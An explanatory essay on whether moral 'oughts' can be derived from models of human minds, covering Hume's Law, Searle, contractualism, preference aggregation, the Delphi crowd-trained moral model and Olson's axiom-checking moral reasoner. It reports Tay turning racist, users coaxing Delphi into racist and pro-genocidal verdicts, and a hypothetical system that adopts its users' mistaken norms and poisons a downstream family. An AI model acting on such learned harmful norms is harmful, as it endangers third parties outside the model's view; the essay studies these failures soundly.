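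Hume's Law comes from a passage in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), which Russell quotes at length in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. Hume noticed that writers on morality would begin with facts about God or human affairs and then suddenly switch from "is" to "ought". He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, so these writers needed to explain how it could follow from premises that didn't contain it.

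The logician Arthur Prior argued in 1960 that logic alone can make the switch. Pigden (2025), in his review of *Barriers to Entailment*, Russell's book on the problem, gives a simplified version of Prior's argument. From "Tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. If this conclusion is a moral claim, we have derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, a moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises. (Prior was a New Zealander.)

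Pigden replies that the moral words in the first argument don't affect its validity, since we could replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and it would still be valid. We can't make this replacement in the conclusion of the second argument alone, but its "either/or" premise already has moral content. Gerhard Schurz proved a similar result that holds even if we treat "ought" as a logical term. If an "ought" appears only in the conclusion of a valid argument, we can replace the act it applies to with any other, so an argument that people ought to shoot New Zealanders would be equally valid if it concluded that people ought to pamper them.

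Russell's proof uses ideal worlds, which are possible situations where everything is as it ought to be. Changing which worlds count as ideal can make a true normative sentence false without affecting whether any descriptive sentence is true. So when the descriptive premises are true, we can usually choose ideal worlds that make the normative conclusion false, which shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

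There are exceptions, and one matters for models of minds. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If Grace could not have read the label on the jar because it was in a language she doesn't know, it is not true that she ought to have read it. This fact about her abilities removes the obligation, whichever worlds we count as ideal. But exceptions of this kind never give Grace an obligation that she could fail to meet.

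The second premise therefore holds with a small amendment, but it doesn't show that there are no facts about right and wrong. Russell proves that claims about the future don't follow from claims about the past either, and Pigden points out that nobody concludes from this that the future is unreal. Forecasters predict tomorrow's weather from today's by adding premises about how weather behaves. A modeller could similarly add a premise about how "ought" depends on what people want, but couldn't check the conclusion by waiting a day, as forecasters can.

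### Whether the extra premise could be true by definition

In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden thinks that Hume's passage rules out only deriving an "ought" by logic alone. He points out that some inferences also depend on what words mean. We can conclude from "Fritz is a bachelor" that Fritz has no wife, but only with the further premise that no bachelor has a wife, which anyone who understands the words will grant. If a principle linking wants to "oughts" were also true by definition, someone with a perfect model of minds would need only to know what the words mean to reach moral conclusions.

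Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to carry out such a derivation:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith.
3. So he has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So he is under an obligation to pay.
5. So he ought to pay.

The first step needs facts about the situation, for example that Jones is speaking seriously and isn't acting in a play. Searle thinks the other steps follow from what "promise", "obligation" and "ought" mean, as long as other things are equal.

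Judith and James Thomson objected that "other things are equal" is really a moral premise, because it implies that Jones has no duty more important than paying, such as saving a relative who will die without the money. Searle had already suggested moving the condition into the conclusion, which becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." Pigden agrees that this answers the objection, because the new conclusion is still a substantial moral claim.

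R. M. Hare's objection is harder to answer. He compares promising to a game, whose rules one can understand without accepting that they are binding. The radical philosopher William Godwin rejected the binding force of promises in 1793. He argued that I should do what is right whether or not I promised to, and that a promise cannot make a wrong act right. His view is eccentric, but he clearly understood the word "promise".

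Pigden makes the same point with the example of a duel. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of deception and would not apologise, so Wellington challenged him. Under the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have apologised or fought. Hardly anyone today would conclude that the challenge morally obliged him to do either. Similarly, Searle's argument shows only that, under the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay.

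Searle first answered that whether to have an institution like promising is a separate question from those asked within it, and that asking within it whether one ought to keep promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. He later argued that people can only have obligations they have in some way accepted, which would exclude Winchelsea's. Pigden replies that consent can't be part of what "obligation" means, because people throughout history have believed in obligations they never accepted. In the Greek myth, for example, Orestes had a duty to avenge his father and a duty not to kill his mother, and had agreed to neither.

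Searle also considered an objection that applies directly to models of minds. An anthropologist could go through all five steps while only reporting what a community thinks, and conclude that *according to them*, Jones ought to pay. Searle correctly answered that this doesn't make the original argument invalid. But a model of minds is in the anthropologist's position, so its conclusion is also qualified by "according to them", however much information it has about the community. Removing that qualification requires accepting the community's rules.

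G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), raises a more general doubt about definitions. Suppose somebody claims that "good" means "what we desire to desire". We can still sensibly ask whether something we desire to desire is good, whereas it would be silly to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought we could sensibly ask the same kind of question about any definition of "good" in natural terms. He called defining it this way the naturalistic fallacy, a phrase that others, including Searle, also use for the step from "is" to "ought".

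One standard reply to the open question argument is that a correct definition need not be obvious, since otherwise philosophers could never learn anything by analysing a concept. Another is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that some philosophers still defend the core of the argument, usually by pointing out that naturalists struggle to explain the role of ethical concepts in deciding what to do. The open question is therefore good evidence that no bridge principle is *obviously* true by definition. One might still be true, but its supporters would have to argue for it.

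### What each bridge principle asks of the model

The main candidates would require a model of minds to calculate quite different things.

| Bridge principle | What the model has to calculate |
|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction: the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences | What each person wants and how strongly, on a scale that allows comparisons between people |
| Ideal observer: the right act is the one an informed and impartial spectator would approve of | How a spectator who has never existed would react |
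| Ideal advisor: a person should do what a fully informed version of herself would want her to do | What she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well |
| Contractualism: the right act follows rules that everyone affected would agree to | What each person stands to gain, what each has to fall back on, and what they would accept |
| Naturalist moral realism: rightness is a natural property that we can discover by investigation | Whatever that property turns out to be, which may involve more than minds |

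Preference satisfaction requires the least idealisation. De Font-Reaulx assumes a one-person version of it for the sake of argument, in which the machine's goal is to maximise its estimate of a human's values. On this view, the machine would buy the smoker his cigarettes.

Hume proposed a version of the ideal observer. According to Pigden, Hume defined a virtue as any trait that gives a pleasant feeling of approval to a spectator who takes a general point of view and has the facts right. Hume would then be deriving an "ought" from facts about human feelings after all. Pigden rejects the definition because we can imagine such a spectator approving of something that isn't a virtue. Even if virtues are the traits such a spectator would approve of, the model has no ideal observers to learn from. It has to extrapolate from ordinary people, and someone has to decide what counts as a general point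 of view.

An ideal advisor is easier to model in simple cases. The second calculation for the smoker, which gave −190, replaces his false belief with a true one and changes nothing else. His advisor would tell him to quit. But this principle is about what is good for the person being advised. If the murderous Grace knew all the facts, she might advise herself to use a poison that is harder to detect. To condemn the murder, the principle needs an addition about other people's interests.

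### Contractualism as a computation

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues) develops the agreement-based principle in the most computational detail. It proposes that ideal moral judgements are the ones rational bargainers would agree to. Since people can't negotiate over everything, they use shortcuts, such as imagining how a negotiation would go or reusing a rule that worked before. According to *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), simulated bargaining can also explain when people think it is fine to break a rule.

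Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would get nothing and so would have no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, is the division with the largest *product* of the two gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. The total is then only $15, but most people would probably consider this division fairer.

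The result also depends on what each person would have if the negotiations failed. If the first person could walk away with $4, the product becomes (x − 4) × 2(10 − x), and she gets seven tokens. This dependence is realistic, but it is a troubling way to decide what is right. A worker with no other way to earn a living may agree to terrible pay and conditions. The bargaining solution predicts such an agreement, and both sides gain from it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people still think such an agreement is wrong, and that contractualist theories often treat equal human rights as outside their scope.

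Changing the terms of the bargain can avoid this result. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing what position they would have in society, and T. M. Scanlon asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject. The worker could reasonably reject a principle that lets employers exploit desperate people, even if she has to accept the job. But "reasonably" is a normative word, so a model can't calculate what people could reasonably reject until somebody specifies what makes a rejection reasonable. *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, a commentary on the theory by Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, argues that the theory treats bargaining from self-interest and justification to others as the same thing, and that explaining moral judgements in unequal situations also requires standards of fairness.

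Levine and colleagues offer their theory as psychology, so it could be entirely correct about how people judge without showing that they judge well. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends the same approach for AI systems. That recommendation relies on the bridge principle, which the psychological evidence doesn't establish.

Naturalist moral realists would test a bridge principle much as scientists test other claims that two things are identical. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that moral rightness is roughly what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally and everyone had full information. If he is correct, a model of people's informed interests could provide most of what is needed to work out what is right. On other naturalist accounts, rightness might depend on facts about health or cooperation that mind reading would not reveal.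 Chemists could show that water is H₂O because this explained how water behaves. Philosophers don't agree on what would count as similar evidence for a claim about what rightness is.

### Adding up people who disagree

Most of these principles require the model to combine the wishes of people who want different things. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to show how. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that a machine's preferences do too, and that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, the machine does as well. Then the machine's utility for an outcome x has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

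U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely. That is a moral argument about impartiality, and knowing more about people's minds would not settle whether to accept it.

Equal weights also mean little unless everyone's utilities are on the same scale, and behaviour doesn't reveal the scale. In the softmax rule, doubling someone's utilities and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. If Tom and Fatima make the same choices equally often, Tom may still care twice as much as Fatima and choose half as carefully. The Nash solution avoids this problem because rescaling one person's gains doesn't change which division has the largest product. In the token example, the second person would get five tokens whether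 each was worth $2 or $200 to her. But for the same reason, how badly anybody needs the tokens doesn't affect the division, except through what they have to fall back on.

Another option is to use only how people rank the outcomes, but then the result depends on the voting rule. Suppose the ten people in Grace's office have to choose a rule about sugar.

| | Always ask | Ask once | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
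| Six people's ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Four people's ranking | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Points (2 for 1st, 1 for 2nd) | 12 | 14 | 4 |

A majority prefers "always ask" to either alternative, but "ask once" wins under the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking. The model could represent all ten rankings correctly and still have no basis for choosing between majority preference and the Borda count. The choice matters in practice because developers often train language models on many people's ratings of their answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the usual way of combining these ratings is equivalent to a Borda count.

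Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question Harsanyi's starting point. People often have no preference between two very different careers but don't consider them equally good. When that happens, no single utility function represents what they want.

### Preferences that adapt to injustice

Even one person's preferences can be a poor guide. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum point out that people adapt what they want to what they can get. Imagine a factory that never promotes women. Leila once hoped to run its laboratory, but after twenty years she no longer wants to. She says she is content, and would turn the job down if offered it.

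If the right act is whatever satisfies Leila's actual preferences, the factory owes her nothing. An ideal advisor may do better. If Leila thinks women make bad managers, correcting this belief might revive her ambition. But she may have no false beliefs and simply have stopped caring. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a preference changed in this way is no more informed or rational than the earlier one, so more information won't determine which the model should respect.

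If a model simulated bargaining between Leila and the factory, she would ask for nothing. If the bargainers didn't know their own sex, as in Rawls's version, they would probably reject the factory's policy. This result comes from the rule about what bargainers may know, since the model has no new information about Leila. A moral realist could also condemn the policy if, as Nussbaum argues, justice depends on what people are able to do and be. A model that measured only Leila's satisfaction would leave out what she is able to do and be.

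Discounting every preference that has adapted to circumstances would be a mistake. A man who loses the use of his legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball has adapted, but few people would consider his new passion a distortion. A good model could trace how his preference and a distorted one each came about, but to treat them differently, it would need a standard for which influences are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that it is not obvious how to draw this line.

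### When everyone in the model agrees

Suppose all ten people in Grace's office want to pour leftover chemicals into a stream, because using a disposal site takes each person an hour a week. A family downstream drinks the water, but the model doesn't include them.

All ten people in the model prefer dumping the chemicals, so there is no disagreement to resolve. Harsanyi's condition therefore requires the machine to favour dumping too, and a bargaining model would reach the same result because nobody objects. More accurate information about the ten people's preferences would only make the machine more confident, unless some of them cared about the family.

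The obvious remedy is to count the family's preferences too, but someone first has to decide whose preferences to include. The family would refuse to drink poison so that ten strangers could save an hour, and if their preferences were included, the total would probably weigh against the dumping. A model of minds might show that the family can suffer, and perhaps that the fish in the stream can too, but a moral premise is still needed to conclude that their suffering counts.

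People who don't exist yet are even harder to include, because they can't bargain and what they will want may depend on what we do now. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgements their theory can't easily explain, including those about animals and future generations. An ideal observer would know about the family, the fish and the unborn, but a machine would have to know about them too to predict the observer's reaction. Similarly, if moral realism is correct, dumping the chemicals could be wrong whatever anybody thinks, and the machine would still recommend it.

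### Replacing preferences with the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. They argue that people build their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to them. Expected utility theory explains how to pursue preferences consistently, but gives almost no basis for judging which ones are acceptable.

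Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers often don't collect preferences at all. People who rate a language model's answers typically judge how helpful or harmful each answer is, rather than say what they want for themselves. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system trained on the average of their judgements will also learn to overlook it. In such cases, they suggest giving more weight to the people the harm affects most. Similarly, most users might enjoy having a system write copyrighted stories for them, but copyright holders could have a right to veto this.

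They also have practical objections to a single machine that serves humanity's combined preferences. Calculating the best plan for everyone would be intractable, no developer has an incentive to build an impartial machine, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

Their alternative is to give each system the norms of its social role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should behave as a good assistant would. It admits when it is unsure what someone wants, and doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable careers is better. It lets people's values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to help them harm others. The assistant still needs theory of mind to estimate the user's goals. In the smoker's case, it would infer that he wants cigarettes and is wrong about the risk, and the norms of its role would presumably require it to tell him he is wrong.

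This seems a better target than raw preferences, because it can take account of Leila's situation or the smoker's mistake. But Hare's objection to Searle applies here too. The standards for a good assistant tell us only what it ought to do according to its role, and some roles are bad. A slave overseer could meet every standard of his job and still act wrongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its norms, which is a contractualist bridge principle. This would protect the family downstream only if somebody recognised that they had a stake.

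## When the people being modelled are morally mistaken

The risk of norm adoption is that a model will act on the mistaken moral views of the people it models. Suppose the ten people in Grace's office think it is fine to pour leftover chemicals into the stream. A model can report this view accurately, but if it also controls the waste tank and acts on it, it will poison the family downstream.

An early example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned what to say from the people it talked to on Twitter. Microsoft took it down within a day because it had become racist and misogynistic. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, notes that in 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and also wrote "I love feminism now". Microsoft had not intended Tay to learn morality from strangers, but a few years later researchers deliberately tried something similar.

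### A model trained on a crowd's judgements

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Most of the judgements came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and many of the situations came from an advice column and from Reddit forums where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. Its verdict is "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

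Delphi's judgments matched those of crowdworkers 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen. The judgments of GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, matched 60.2% of the time without examples and 82.8% with thirty.

Delphi gave some bizarre answers. It labelled practising the drums "okay" at 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30, and torturing a cat "okay" if nobody else saw it. It labelled genocide "wrong", but "okay" if it created jobs. Hardly any of the crowdworkers who supplied its training judgements believe these things, so Delphi predicted their judgements badly in these cases. A more accurate model would correct such answers, but it would also reproduce the crowdworkers' real prejudices more faithfully.

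Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%, so some of the original disagreements may have accurately described an unfair world. The researchers counted every disagreement as an error because they assumed that everybody has all of these rights, a moral standard they did not get from the crowd.

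### Whether Delphi described or judged

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a descriptive model. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that it cannot be purely descriptive. Its training data record what some people said, but Delphi outputs judgments such as "It's wrong", which are claims about how one ought to behave. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, argues that one can't expect such a model to do more than mimic the population that supplied its data.

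Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average opinion as the correct one. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very close because the ox has a measurable weight. They argue that morality has no such measurable answer, and that societies improve their moral views through debate and dissent, which a model trained on past opinions leaves out. They add that nobody is clearly accountable for Delphi's verdicts. Each crowdworker can answer for their own judgements, but none controls Delphi's output on a new case.

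In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that they built Delphi from descriptive claims, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad". But Delphi's answers leave out the words "people think". If an answer instead read "most of our American crowdworkers would call this wrong", it would be no more a moral judgement than an opinion poll is. Talat and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that providing a moral judgement is normative regardless of context.

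However, a label makes no difference once another program acts on the answer. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally acceptable sentences for a story-writing program, and other researchers used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. In both cases the crowd's opinions determine what the system does, so the system uses them as norms.

The public also treated Delphi as a judge. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days, and users later had to accept conditions before asking anything.

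The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), is more careful. It says that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and notes that the crowdworkers were mainly educated and white. The preprint said that Delphi gives the "correct" judgement 92.8% of the time, but the journal version reports this figure as agreement with crowdworkers. It also states that Delphi is not ready to guide anybody's decisions. Jiang and colleagues thus concede much of what the critics said about the meaning of the score, but they still think that learning from a crowd is a good foundation if designers add principles to correct it.

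### Why a true moral belief may be luck

Olson argues in his 2025 thesis that even if a better Delphi got every answer right, it still wouldn't *know* right from wrong, because it would only have been lucky in the people it learned from.

His argument draws on the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's account of luck. Pritchard imagines Gullible Joe, who believes whatever people tell him. As a joke, his friends tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true, but he doesn't know it is, because he would have believed his friends even if the moon were made of rock. A scientist who had tested the moon with her instruments would know, since they would have given a different result for rock.

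Pritchard calls this veritic epistemic luck. A belief is lucky in this way if it is true but would have been false in many nearby possible worlds, which are situations only slightly different from the real one, where the person formed the belief by the same method. Olson applies the idea to a system that learns morality only from others:

1. Harming people is wrong, whatever anybody believes about it.
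2. The system believes this only because its trainers said so.
3. The trainers could easily have said the opposite. They might have been trolls, or they might have been joking or tired.
4. In that case, the system would have believed that harming people is permissible, which would have been false.
5. So the system's true belief is a matter of luck, and it does not amount to knowledge.

Olson defends the first premise by assuming moral realism, but the argument works on any view in which the trainers can't make harm permissible just by saying that it is, including most forms of contractualism.

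The third premise is weaker. Joe relied on one group of friends, but Delphi learned from a large number of crowdworkers. Suppose each crowdworker mislabels one situation in ten, independently of the others. A majority of three will then be wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%, with the rate falling further as the group grows. A world in which nearly all crowdworkers approve of murder is not nearby. If we counted it as nearby, we would also have to say that nobody can learn from books that Paris is the capital of France, since all the authors could have lied. Olson replies that people can check factual claims with their senses, whereas nobody can see or hear that an act is wrong. This is a real difference, but we usually say that people know facts they have never checked.

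The calculation assumes that the crowdworkers' mistakes are independent, but asking more people doesn't cancel out a prejudice they share. Talat and colleagues point out that in some parts of Europe a majority of people hold prejudices against Roma, and that 19th-century institutions justified slavery. In a society that accepted slavery, asking a thousand people instead of three would only have made a model more confident that slavery was fine. A model that learned to condemn slavery from people today is right partly because of when its developers built it. Olson's argument is therefore convincing for questions that whole societies get wrong, and much less so for questions like whether murder is wrong.

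### Checking a norm before adopting it

Olson's solution is to give the system some moral principles that it does not learn from the people around it. Before the system adopts a norm, a "moral reasoner" checks the norm against these principles. The moral reasoner consists of a small set of moral axioms, background knowledge about the world, and rules for drawing conclusions from the two.

Suppose one of the system's axioms forbids harming people, and its knowledge base includes the fact that drunk driving harms people. It can then prove that drunk driving is wrong. If everyone around it says drunk driving is fine, it records this as their belief but does not adopt it. In a video game where crashes hurt nobody, the proof would fail, and the system could accept the players' view.

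Many norms have no connection to the axioms. A ban on harm doesn't determine whether one may slurp soup from the bowl, for example, so the system adopts whatever the people around it believe. Olson summarizes this approach as doing what the Romans believe one should do, "unless the Romans are wrong." The system can therefore learn local customs and still reject cruel ones.

### The inverted world

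To test this, Olson used the questionnaires on moral and conventional violations that psychologists have given to children and psychopathic offenders. They include questions about whether an act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it.

Olson collected 133 descriptions of violations from earlier studies. Removing duplicates left 109, of which 34 were moral and 75 were conventional. He then created two versions of the training data. The Normal World contains the usual norms, and the Inverted World reverses them, so that hitting people, talking back to a teacher and eating with one's fingers are all obligatory.

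He ran the same system with and without a moral reasoner. Both versions learned a population's norms by his method of weighing what its members say. Six of the moral reasoner's seven axioms forbade harming people, encroaching on their freedom, treating them unfairly, keeping necessary resources from them, lying, and breaking agreements. The seventh required helping others.

The table shows how many answers were right. For a moral violation, the right answer in either world is that it is wrong. For a convention, the right answer is whatever the local population believes.

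| Test | Without moral reasoner | With moral reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal World, all 109 cases | 109 | 109 |
| Inverted World, 34 moral cases | 0 | 28 |
| of these, 27 that depend on a prohibition | 0 | 27 |
| of these, 7 that depend on the duty to help | 0 | 1 |
| Inverted World, 75 conventions | 75 | 74 |

The moral reasoner also justified its answer in each of the 28 moral cases it got right, and 26 of those justifications cited the axiom Olson had expected. The other two were understandable. In one, it classified coercing someone with a gun as harm rather than as an attack on their freedom. Its one mistake on conventions was to conclude that talking back to a teacher is harmful, and therefore wrong.

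The duty to help did badly because it doesn't imply a duty to help any particular person. A ban on all harm also forbids hitting, since hitting is a kind of harm, but someone with a duty to help people could fulfil it by helping somebody other than this injured man. The system therefore couldn't use the duty to reject the inverted population's view that people should not help the injured. Olson suggests adding more specific duties, such as helping anyone who is unconscious, or teaching the system to recognise that leaving a person on the street can cause harm.

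The score of 0 out of 34 was inevitable, because a system that accepts whatever people say will also accept inverted norms. The figures of 28 and 74 are more informative, because they show that a few axioms can block many bad norms without preventing a system from learning harmless customs.

But the conditions were favourable. Olson gave the system the norms as logical formulas rather than English sentences. He added 120 facts and 20 rules to its background knowledge, including a rule that it is discriminatory to banish someone for being disabled. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a violation was moral or conventional, he chose the label that fitted his axioms.

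More importantly, he inverted only the norms and left the facts unchanged. When a community is badly wrong about morality, it is often wrong about the facts too. Grace's colleagues might sincerely tell the system that the stream makes the chemicals harmless. If the system accepted this as fact, it could not prove that dumping harms anyone, so its axiom against harm would not protect the family.

### Who chooses the axioms

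The axioms also have to be written by someone, and Olson himself raises the objection that his proposal gives this person a higher status than the people who supply the other norms. If another person could easily have written different axioms, even a belief the system proves from them is true by luck.

Olson replies that the axioms should be few and very abstract, so that they depend less on any one society. The people who write them should imagine that they don't know their own position in society, as Rawls proposed. Olson is not sure that this fully answers the objection, and his experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. His axioms forbid all lying and breaking of agreements, but many people would lie to a murderer to protect a friend. He admits that the ban on harm would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a patient. He suggests that the axioms might only provide reasons for or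 against an act, with a human making the final judgement. However, that human could share the errors the axioms were meant to catch.

Someone else could reasonably have chosen other axioms. Olson (2022) lists several possible sources, including the Ten Commandments, Kant's ethics and Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory whose principles include respect for authority. The experiment scored the system as mistaken when it condemned talking back to a teacher, but that judgment would have been correct under an axiom about authority. The test therefore measures how well the system applies its axioms and cannot show that the axioms are right.

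Making the axioms more abstract helps people agree on them, but the axioms then settle fewer questions. A slave owner could agree that harming people is wrong but deny that slaves are people in the relevant sense or that slavery harms them. The system would have to answer those questions from its background knowledge, much of which also comes from people.

### Correcting teachers by their own principles

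A system might instead look for contradictions in what its teachers believe. In the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, one compares general principles with judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less defensible until they fit together. Jiang and colleagues think that machines will also need to combine principles with judgements about cases. Their model Delphi supplies the judgements, and they experimented with two ways of correcting it.

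Crowdworkers labelled about 78,000 more questions that visitors had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other social identities. A model also trained on these labels disagreed with 0.7% of the human rights statements, down from 1.3%.

The other, Delphi-Hybrid, adds rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Given "mass genocide for greater good", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, on rewordings of it and on its parts, and adds the rules' verdicts. Delphi rates achieving a greater good as positive and mass genocide as negative, and mass genocide also breaks the rule against killing. The program searches for the largest set of verdicts that don't contradict each other and takes a majority vote among them, which in this case gives a negative answer. Delphi's verdict on the whole phrase counts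 three times as much as the verdict of any one rule.

Delphi-Hybrid scored 3.7% higher than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the public and 2.0% lower on ordinary ones. But a majority vote of five annotators determined the correct answer to each difficult question. The improvement shows that rules can stop Delphi from misrepresenting what people think about genocide, but not that they can correct a view most people hold, because the test would count any such correction as a mistake.

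A system could not correct people's moral mistakes by appealing to consistency alone. People in the Inverted World who thought it a duty both to harm others and to hit them would not be contradicting themselves. Real communities are usually less consistent, so a system could point out their contradictions. Grace's colleagues would be outraged if somebody poisoned their coffee, yet they dump chemicals into the stream the family drinks from, and a system could ask them what the difference is. They might stop dumping the chemicals, or decide that poisoning only matters when it happens to people they know. Either would remove the contradiction, so the system would need a reason other than consistency to prefer the more humane answer.

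Reflective equilibrium also conflicts with Olson's approach. Rawls allowed people to revise their principles, whereas Olson wants axioms that no amount of data can override, because someone could easily feed a machine millions of malicious examples. Fixed axioms protect the system from this kind of manipulation, but they also prevent good arguments from correcting a bad axiom. Allowing revision is risky too, because a system that could be persuaded to allow lying to a murderer might also be persuaded to allow things that it shouldn't.

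### What is wrong with taking someone's word

People get many of their moral views from others too, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a problem. Suppose Grace asks a wise friend whether it is all right to dump the chemicals. He says it isn't, and she believes him without asking why. If he is reliable enough, her belief is not true merely by luck, and she may well know that dumping them is wrong.

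Alison Hills, who wrote *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), thinks that Grace still lacks moral understanding. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills distinguishes this from moral knowledge and takes it to consist of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Grace can't explain what is wrong with dumping, and she might not realise that burying the chemicals next to the family's well would be just as bad. Hills also argues that deferring to others is incompatible with morally worthy action, as *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports. On this view, Grace does the right thing by leaving the stream alone but deserves less moral credit for it.

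This complaint differs from Olson's because a more reliable adviser would make Grace's belief less lucky but would not give her any more understanding.

*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony provides at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that Grace would do better to ignore reliable advice. That seems right, especially when other people bear the consequences. The family is safe if Grace follows her friend's advice, whether or not she could have worked out what to do herself. A machine that deferred to reliable advisers could protect the family too, but someone would have to identify those advisers, and the majority in Grace's office would not be among them.

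By Hills's criteria, Delphi does poorly because it gives a verdict without a reason. Olson's system does somewhat better. It can explain that hitting is wrong because it harms someone, and apply the same axiom to kinds of harm that nobody has mentioned to it. But it can't explain why harming people is wrong. Olson thinks people can't either, and that asking for a justification at that point seems out of place.

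## Whether language models make moral judgements or predict them

Delphi gave only verdicts, but a current language model can explain at length why Grace's colleagues should not dump chemicals into a stream that a family drinks from. It can compare the family's illness with the hour a week that the colleagues save, and answer objections. However, language models learn from text that is full of moral explanations, so the model may simply have predicted what a thoughtful person would write.

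When asked whether dumping the chemicals is wrong, a model might in effect be predicting what people do, what people say one should do, or which answer its human raters would have liked. All of these often agree with sound moral judgement, so we can learn much about what the model is doing only from cases where they disagree.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues proposed a way to test models for more than good predictions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their distinction as one between moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Ethics benchmarks typically measure moral performance.

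Suppose two systems both choose the right patient in 500 test cases about organ transplants. One has learned to compare how badly the patients need the organ. The other has learned to choose whichever patient the case describes at greater length, because the people who wrote the cases said more about the patient they favoured. The second system will fail as soon as a hospital gives it records of equal length. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, Haas and colleagues think that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

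*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why a model's moral competence is hard to establish. One reason is the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Moral decisions also depend on many interacting considerations, so a model may reach the right answer by relying on the wrong one. And a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks, so one good answer need not reflect a stable view.

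A model may have memorised published test questions, so Haas and colleagues call for new ones that would mislead a system relying on resemblance to familiar cases. *Moral evaluations*, a Stanford course page by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two cases that could serve this purpose. In both, a couple want a child but the husband is infertile. In the first, the husband's father sleeps with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the second, the husband's father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. A man fathers a child with his son's wife in both cases, so a system that relies on resemblance might condemn both as incest. A competent system should respond to the deception and the consent. Testers can then change one detail at a time and check that the answer changes only when the detail matters morally.

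The course page also records the objection that people might not meet the same standard. People often repeat familiar arguments too. But a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so a case that is new to a person may not be new to the model. Testers therefore have to work harder to find cases that are new to it.

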